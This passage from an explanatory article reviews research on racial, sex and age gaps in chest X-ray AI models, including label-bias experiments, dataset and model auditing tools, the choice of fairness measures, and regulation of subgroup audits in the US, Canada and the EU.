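Seyyed-Kalantari and her co-authors published a joint reply to the two critiques in *Nature Medicine* in 2022. Lee (2022) lists the reply among the references of his article in *Diagnosis*.

### Later work from the critics

The Imperial group then studied when label bias leads to a difference between groups. Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023), in *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*, first measured how easily a network can tell two groups of patients apart in five datasets of skin images, retinal images and chest X-rays. The AUC ranged from 0.64 for sex in retinal images to 0.99 for sex in the Boston X-rays, and on chest X-rays it was above 0.9 for sex, race and age.

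Jones and colleagues then relabeled a random 25% of the sick patients in one group as healthy, in the training data only, and compared the resulting models with ones trained on the original labels. Where the network could not easily tell the groups apart, accuracy did not fall significantly for either. The easier the groups were to tell apart, the more accuracy fell in the mislabeled group, while the other group was mostly unharmed. They explain that a network that can recognize a group learns a separate rule for it, including the mistakes in its labels. If the network can't recognize the group, any damage spreads to everyone, and an audit that compares groups will not detect it.

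Doctors' missed diagnoses on chest X-rays could therefore lead a model to make unequal errors, as Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues suspected. The experiment doesn't show how often doctors missed disease in these archives, because the researchers inserted the errors themselves and treated the test labels as correct.

Glocker, Jones and colleagues tested a foundation model on the Stanford images in *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* (2023). They resampled the test set to correct for differences in race, age and prevalence, using a method from their earlier paper *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (2023). They measured performance as the share of true cases the model found minus the share of non-cases it wrongly flagged. Compared with the average across groups, performance on "no finding" was 6.8% to 7.8%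 lower for women, and performance on pleural effusion was 10.7% to 11.6% lower for Black patients.

Glocker and colleagues describe these results as in line with the 2021 study. The results show that a model can have gaps that prevalence and age don't explain. But the team tested a DenseNet, the type of network used in 2021, and its gaps were substantially smaller than the foundation model's. It is still unclear how much of the 2021 result would remain after the same correction, and resampling doesn't correct wrong labels. The team also couldn't trace the source of the foundation model's bias, though they note that over 700,000 of its more than 800,000 training X-rays came from India.

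Glocker, a leading critic of the 2021 study, agrees with Seyyed-Kalantari that audits are needed. He said in RSNA's *AI Chest X-ray Model Analysis Reveals Race and Sex Bias* (2023) that "dataset size alone does not guarantee a better or fairer model", and he wants bias analysis to be part of developing and auditing foundation models.

### Reducing a gap by collecting different data

Gaps can also arise because the training data contain too few examples of a group, or because patients in that group vary more. Nadkarni and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, developed a measure, AEquity, to detect this early. They train an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs data, on samples of increasing size and track how its error falls. A higher AEquity value means a group is harder to learn and needs more or better data.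 Developers can compare each group's value with the value for both groups combined to decide whether to collect balanced data or concentrate on one group.

The team calculated AEquity from 1,024 chest X-rays, half from Black patients and half from white patients, and used it to choose training sets of 30,000. The gap in AUC between the two groups narrowed by between 29% and 96.5%, depending on the diagnosis. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, the AUC rose from 0.64 to 0.69 for Black patients and from 0.69 to 0.70 for white patients. The 29% reduction, for consolidation, is less encouraging because the AUC fell by 0.04 in both groups. The gap in missed disease between Black patients on Medicaid and white patients narrowed by a third.

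These results suggest that the choice of training data causes part of the gap, since the team reduced the gap without changing any labels. The results do not rule out label bias, which Nadkarni and colleagues did not examine in the X-rays because they had no better diagnoses to compare the labels with.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Researchers can test for the effects of age and prevalence with the archives they already have. If a gap disappears once the groups in the test set have the same ages and the same share of sick patients, those differences explain it. Testing for label bias requires new diagnoses, which several radiologists could make by re-reading a sample of the images without knowing each patient's group. Researchers could then score the same model against the old and new labels. If the gap is smaller with the new labels, faulty labels created part of it,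 and if it is larger, the old labels missed disease that the model also misses.

Yang and colleagues came closest to this in their comparison with radiologists, since report-reading software can't have caused the model's larger gaps. They also found larger gaps on a Vietnamese set of 5,323 images. When they asked three radiologists to guess patients' race from 480 X-rays, the radiologists did barely better than chance, but they were fairly good at recognising sex. Re-reading images without patient details should therefore protect the labels better against racial bias than against bias by sex.

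Radiologists can't find disease that doesn't show on the X-ray, however many times they read it. To identify such disease, researchers need confirmed clinical outcomes, such as a later CT scan or biopsy. Zhang and colleagues tried two rough substitutes from hospital records, death in hospital and length of stay. Among patients to whom the model gave the same probability of "no finding", those whose ethnicity was recorded as "Other" died more often and stayed longer. Length of stay also varied by age, but Zhang and colleagues could not tell whether this came from faulty labels or from ordinary differences in the care of older people.

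Better outcome data could still be biased. Zhang and colleagues cite research showing that Black patients are less likely than white patients to receive diagnostic imaging in emergency departments, even after adjustment for other factors. If a patient never gets a follow-up scan, there may be no confirmed diagnosis to compare with the model's label.

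## What an audit should test and who should require it

In the 2021 paper, Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues suggest that regulators check medical algorithms for underdiagnosis before approving them, "particularly in the case of triage", where wrongly labeling a sick patient healthy delays care. They also want practitioners to compare underdiagnosis rates between groups while developing a model and again after deployment. How often to repeat the check would depend on the tool's clinical use and the likely biases in its data.

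They did not propose a pass mark, so a regulator following their advice would still have to decide how large a gap should block approval, and whether a company that discloses a gap may sell its product anyway. They asked for studies of which fairness measures suit which uses, so that policymakers could standardize the checks, and they expected the rules to change as research advanced.

### A longer model card

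A model card, also called a model facts label, is a short document telling users what a model is for, how its developers tested it and where it fails. In *Benchmarking bias* (2023), Heming, Abdalla, senior author Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues observe that cards for medical AI usually give only overall performance. They want cards to report results for more social groups, including by language, education and income, and also by imaging machine, hospital department, patient anatomy and the way a disease appears on the image.

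For each group, the card shows a gap, ΔM = M(subgroup) − M(overall), where M can be any performance measure, such as sensitivity (the share of sick patients the model flags). A negative gap means the model does worse for the group than for patients overall.

This measure is easy to read, but it understates differences for large groups because the overall score includes the group itself. Suppose a model flags 90% of sick patients in one group and 70% in another. If the groups have equal numbers of sick patients, the card shows gaps of +10 and −10 points. If the second group has nine-tenths of the sick patients, the card shows a gap of only −2 for it, although it is 20 points behind the first group. Women are about half of most patient populations, so a card would show roughly half of the difference between women and men. Comparing the groups directly avoids this problem.

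The team's chest X-ray example uses a classifier from the 2020 CheXclusion work, trained on Stanford images. The team tested it on 197,540 X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at Trillium Health Partners, a hospital network in Mississauga, near Toronto. Nobody retrained the model or adjusted its cut-off for the new hospital. It sorted images into normal and abnormal with 76% accuracy, with similar results for both sexes and for three ancestry groups. The model had low sensitivity but raised few false alarms in patients under 40 and in the emergency room. The pattern was reversed in patients over 65 and in intensive care. Most surprisingly, sensitivity and specificity (the share of healthy patients whom the model clears) differed by 23% between a GE machine and a Varian machine.

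The age result agrees with the 2021 findings from Boston and Stanford, but the earlier gap between the sexes did not reappear. The ancestry result is weaker evidence of equal performance, since the researchers inferred ancestry from patients' names and put African and Indian names in one group. A gap that affected only Black patients could easily go undetected in that combined group. The difference between machines is also hard to interpret, because a hospital may use one machine mainly for its sickest patients. A card that lists each factor separately can't show how much of the difference comes from the patients.

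A second example, on mammograms from Emory University, better supports the extra factors. The classifier performed similarly across racial groups but worse on dense breast tissue, which is more common in Asian and Black women. Heming and colleagues argue that adjusting the model by race would be a mistake because it would cause more false alarms for Black women with low breast density and still miss cancers in white women with dense breasts. A developer who knows that density is the problem can adjust for it instead.

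Heming and colleagues admit that a "good grade" on the card does not guarantee fairness. The card compares a model's output with recorded diagnoses, which may be biased. The researchers regard the effect on patients' health as the ultimate test.

### Auditing the data first

An audit can also start before anyone trains a model. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) presents G-AUDIT, a tool developed by a team from Johns Hopkins University and the FDA to look for features a model could use as a shortcut. G-AUDIT gives each recorded attribute two scores. Utility measures how strongly the attribute is associated with the diagnosis, and detectability measures how well a program can infer the attribute from the image or record. If both are high, a model may learn to recognize the attribute and guess the diagnosis from it.

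In 25,331 images of skin lesions, the attributes with the highest combined scores were the year of collection and the image's height and width, which probably reveal the camera or clinic. The team estimated that relying on such a shortcut could lower a model's AUC by about 0.2 at worst. Skin colour had a utility of zero to three decimal places. A model trained on the images could still work less well on dark skin, because the score measures association with the diagnosis, not whether there are enough examples to learn from.

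The team found something similar when they looked for stigmatizing language in doctors' notes. For two of three tasks, the clinical specialty had higher utility than the patient's race or sex. But about 95% of the pediatric patients in the data were Black, so a model that relied on specialty could still treat racial groups differently. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* reported in August 2026 that the researchers plan to expand the tool.

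G-AUDIT supports Heming and colleagues' argument for looking beyond demographics, but it can't replace a test of the finished model. A strong association between race and diagnosis could reflect either a real difference in prevalence or label bias.

### Fairness measures that conflict

An auditor has to choose which errors to compare, since a model usually cannot equalise all of them. Let d be the share of a group that is sick, u its underdiagnosis rate and f its false-alarm rate. The share of the group's all-clears that are wrong is then

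du / (du + (1 − d)(1 − f)).

Suppose a model misses 20% of sick patients and raises false alarms for 10% of healthy ones in each of two groups. If half of the first group is sick, 18% of the patients the model clears actually have the disease, compared with 5% in the second group if a fifth of that group is sick. To make an all-clear equally reliable for both, the developer would have to let at least one error rate differ between the groups. A model that never missed disease would avoid this conflict, but no real classifier achieves that.

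The right measure therefore depends on how a clinic uses the tool. If the tool orders a queue, the underdiagnosis rate is a sensible first choice, because it shows what share of sick patients the tool sends to the back. If an all-clear ends a patient's care, the doctor also needs to know how often all-clears are wrong.

A regulator who insisted on equal underdiagnosis rates would push developers to set a separate cut-off for each group, despite the drawbacks Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues listed. Two sexes, five age bands and six racial categories would already require 60 cut-offs. If the regulator also wanted equal false-alarm rates, a developer might have to randomise some of one group's results. The 2021 team doubted that it is ethical to make a model worse on purpose.

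### Small groups and missing records

Intersectional subgroups quickly become too small to test. The 2021 team left out any group with 15 or fewer members, but slightly larger groups still give very uncertain results. With 16 sick patients, a true underdiagnosis rate of 20% could appear as anything from about 0% to 40%. An auditor needs roughly 290 sick patients in each group to distinguish a rate of 20% from one of 30% by the usual statistical standards. Images of Native American patients made up 0.29% of the Boston images with race recorded, so the test set of 36,421 images contained at most about a hundred of them, including images of healthy patients.

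Testing more combinations also produces more false discoveries. Adding three insurance types to the 60 combinations of sex, age and race makes 180. If the model treated them all equally, about nine would still appear significantly different at the 5% level. An auditor could limit this by naming the most important combinations in advance and pooling data from several hospitals.

Pooling doesn't help if nobody recorded the attribute. Heming and colleagues say that race cannot be part of the analysis if hospitals did not collect it, and Dagne and Seyyed-Kalantari want the federal government to solve this problem in Canada. Canada's privacy commissioners are more cautious. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health and Health Research* (FPT Privacy Regulators, 2026), a resolution they adopted in September, urges developers to minimise the personal information they use and to remove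 identifying details wherever possible. It also calls for representative training data and warns that the risk of harm increases when characteristics such as race and gender intersect. A developer can hardly check how representative the data are, or whether these harms occur, without recording those characteristics. One way to reconcile these aims would be to let an auditor see patients' race while withholding it from the model and the clinic.

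### Why one test before deployment is not enough

A model that passes an audit at one hospital may fail at another. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained models with methods meant to reduce gaps between groups. The methods worked on images like those used in training, but the gaps often reappeared at new hospitals. The Trillium results suggest that even moving a tool from intensive care to the emergency room of the same hospital can change which patients it misses.

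This is a problem for any scheme that relies on a single approval. A regulator can require tests at several outside hospitals, but not at every hospital that will later buy the tool. Machines, patients and software also change after the purchase. Testing again after deployment, a 2021 recommendation, is therefore as important as testing before it, although Seyyed-Kalantari's interviews focus more on the earlier test.

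Hospitals can test a tool locally without risk to patients by running it silently. The software analyses each new image, but staff don't see the output and treat patients as usual. UHN's *Empowering Fair and Responsible AI* lists silent deployment as the third of four stages in AFFRM-AI, a framework from a cancer research programme at Toronto's University Health Network. Regular use with continuing monitoring comes afterwards. A silent test shows which patients the tool would have missed, but not whether it improves anyone's health, because it doesn't affect their care. Heming and colleagues' ultimate test can begin only when doctors act on the output, in a trial or in ordinary use. An audit can therefore check error rates before deployment, but it can't be completed by then.

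*The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) describes a broader procedure than an underdiagnosis check. The auditor starts with the clinical task, identifies possible errors and the harm they would do, and then tests for them. Methods include comparing subgroups, looking for unexpected patterns in the model's mistakes, and deliberately trying to make it fail. The last two could reveal problems that a fixed list of demographic groups would miss, such as the solitary abnormalities that the Trillium classifier often overlooked. But they rely more on the auditor's judgment, which makes them harder for a regulator to standardize. Liu and colleagues make developers and users jointly responsible for auditing. Their team includes Glocker, who criticized the 2021 study, and Ghassemi, who co-wrote it.

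### The case against a compulsory audit

Industry groups have objected mainly to AI device rules in general, not to fairness audits. McCarty (2025), in *Device makers wary of FDA guidance for AI-enabled software functions*, reported that two major trade associations considered the FDA's draft guidance at least partly redundant. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework*, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce warned in October 2026 that poorly calibrated rules could delay patients' access to useful tools, discourage investment and give foreign competitors the lead. The Chamber was responding to the FDA's August discussion paper on generative AI (FDA, 2026), so its comments apply to X-ray classifiers only by analogy.

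The Chamber does not oppose testing. It says rules can be badly calibrated "in either direction" and asks for requirements that increase with a device's risk. Auditing triage tools first would be consistent with that. The Chamber also wants regulators to consider both kinds of error, sending people to care they don't need and failing to send people who need it. This is a fair criticism of an audit that measures only underdiagnosis, since a developer could pass it by flagging nearly everyone.

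A more serious objection is that patients lose the benefit of a tool while they wait for it. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues themselves mention a global shortage of radiologists and early results showing that AI can reduce underdiagnosis overall. Suppose that doctors working alone miss 20% of sick patients in one group and 30% in another, and that a new tool reduces these rates to 10% and 25%. Both groups are better off, but the gap between them has grown from 10 percentage points to 15. If each group has 1,000 sick patients a year, a regulator who blocks the tool because of the gap leaves 150 more patients undiagnosed each year.

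This argument is strong for a tool that gives doctors a second opinion. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had good reason to single out triage, where the argument is weaker because moving some patients up a queue moves others down. A sick patient whom the tool labels "no finding" may wait longer than they would without the tool, so a gap between groups can leave one of them worse off than before.

The objection also applies more to a pass mark than to a duty to test and publish. Running a finished model on archived images costs little compared with a clinical trial, but collecting reliable diagnoses and records of race can be expensive. A regulator could require developers to report gaps and compare them with those of doctors working without the tool, then refuse approval only if the tool would leave a group worse off.

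An audit required only for commercial approval would not cover software that hospitals build themselves. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, argues that Congress should create a separate framework for AI developed and used in academic medical centres, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. He thinks regulators should oversee these systems, but not as commercial devices.

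### What regulators ask for

The closest US equivalent to the 2021 proposal is the FDA's draft *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025). The FDA wants manufacturers to collect evidence on whether a device benefits all relevant demographic groups similarly, such as groups defined by race, ethnicity, sex and age. The draft also refers to subgroup analysis as a check for bias, according to *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*, an article from the law firm Fenwick.

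Some of its other recommendations would address weaknesses of the 2021 study. Test data should generally come from different hospitals than the development data. If clinicians provide the reference diagnoses, the manufacturer should report how many took part, what information they had and how much they disagreed. But the FDA says "should" means recommended, not required. The draft does mention one legal duty, to submit plans for enrolling diverse participants in studies of certain devices. That duty affects who is in a study, not how large a gap is acceptable. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported in October that finalizing the guidance is a top priority for fiscal 2027, though the final version would still be guidance.

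Two US rules from 2024 cover clinical decision tools more generally. Under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, health providers that receive federal money must make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use traits such as race, sex or age as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. The rule does not require subgroup results. A chest X-ray classifier receives only the image, so the duty to identify such inputs fits it poorly, though the general ban on discrimination still applies. The other rule requires developers of certified health record software to tell users about the predictive tools they supply, including how fair the predictions are. In December 2025 the health department proposed removing that requirement.

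In its 2025 guidance on machine learning devices, Health Canada asks manufacturers to consider sex, gender and other aspects of identity using SGBA Plus, a federal method that accounts for how these factors combine. This is closer to an intersectional analysis than the FDA's list of separate traits, but like the FDA's guidance, it is not legally binding. The privacy commissioners want governments to legally require developers and users of health AI to have governance frameworks based on risk assessments, but they do not specify a test of medical devices by subgroup.

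The European Union's AI Act is the firmest of these. It requires the instructions for a high-risk system to include, "when appropriate", its performance for specific groups of people. The version adopted in 2024 applied these duties to medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as August 2028.

### What hospitals can do themselves

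Much of the local testing will fall to hospitals, and so far the guidance for them is mostly voluntary. On 26 October 2026, the University of Toronto's Temerty Centre for AI Research and Education in Medicine (T-CAIREM) released a free governance framework developed with input from all 15 members of the city's academic hospital network. It covers each tool from evaluation and purchase through monitoring and retirement, and assigns responsibility for each decision. T-CAIREM warns that a tool may work well in one hospital but not in another.

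The framework *AFFRM AI* asks teams to map the "intersecting identities" that contribute to unequal health in the patients they want to help, and recommends first considering solutions without AI. Vector Institute's *A strategic blueprint for safe health AI implementation* offers Ontario hospitals criteria for regular equity audits and software for evaluating fairness. In the United States, Duke University (2026) recommends that health systems monitor each model's fairness as well as its performance, and make clear who is responsible for the risks.

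A large hospital network could follow this advice for broad groups such as women or patients under 40. A small hospital may take years to see 290 sick patients from a minority group, so its own monitoring could miss a serious gap. It would have to share results with other hospitals or rely on the manufacturer, which can combine results by race only if the hospitals record race the same way.
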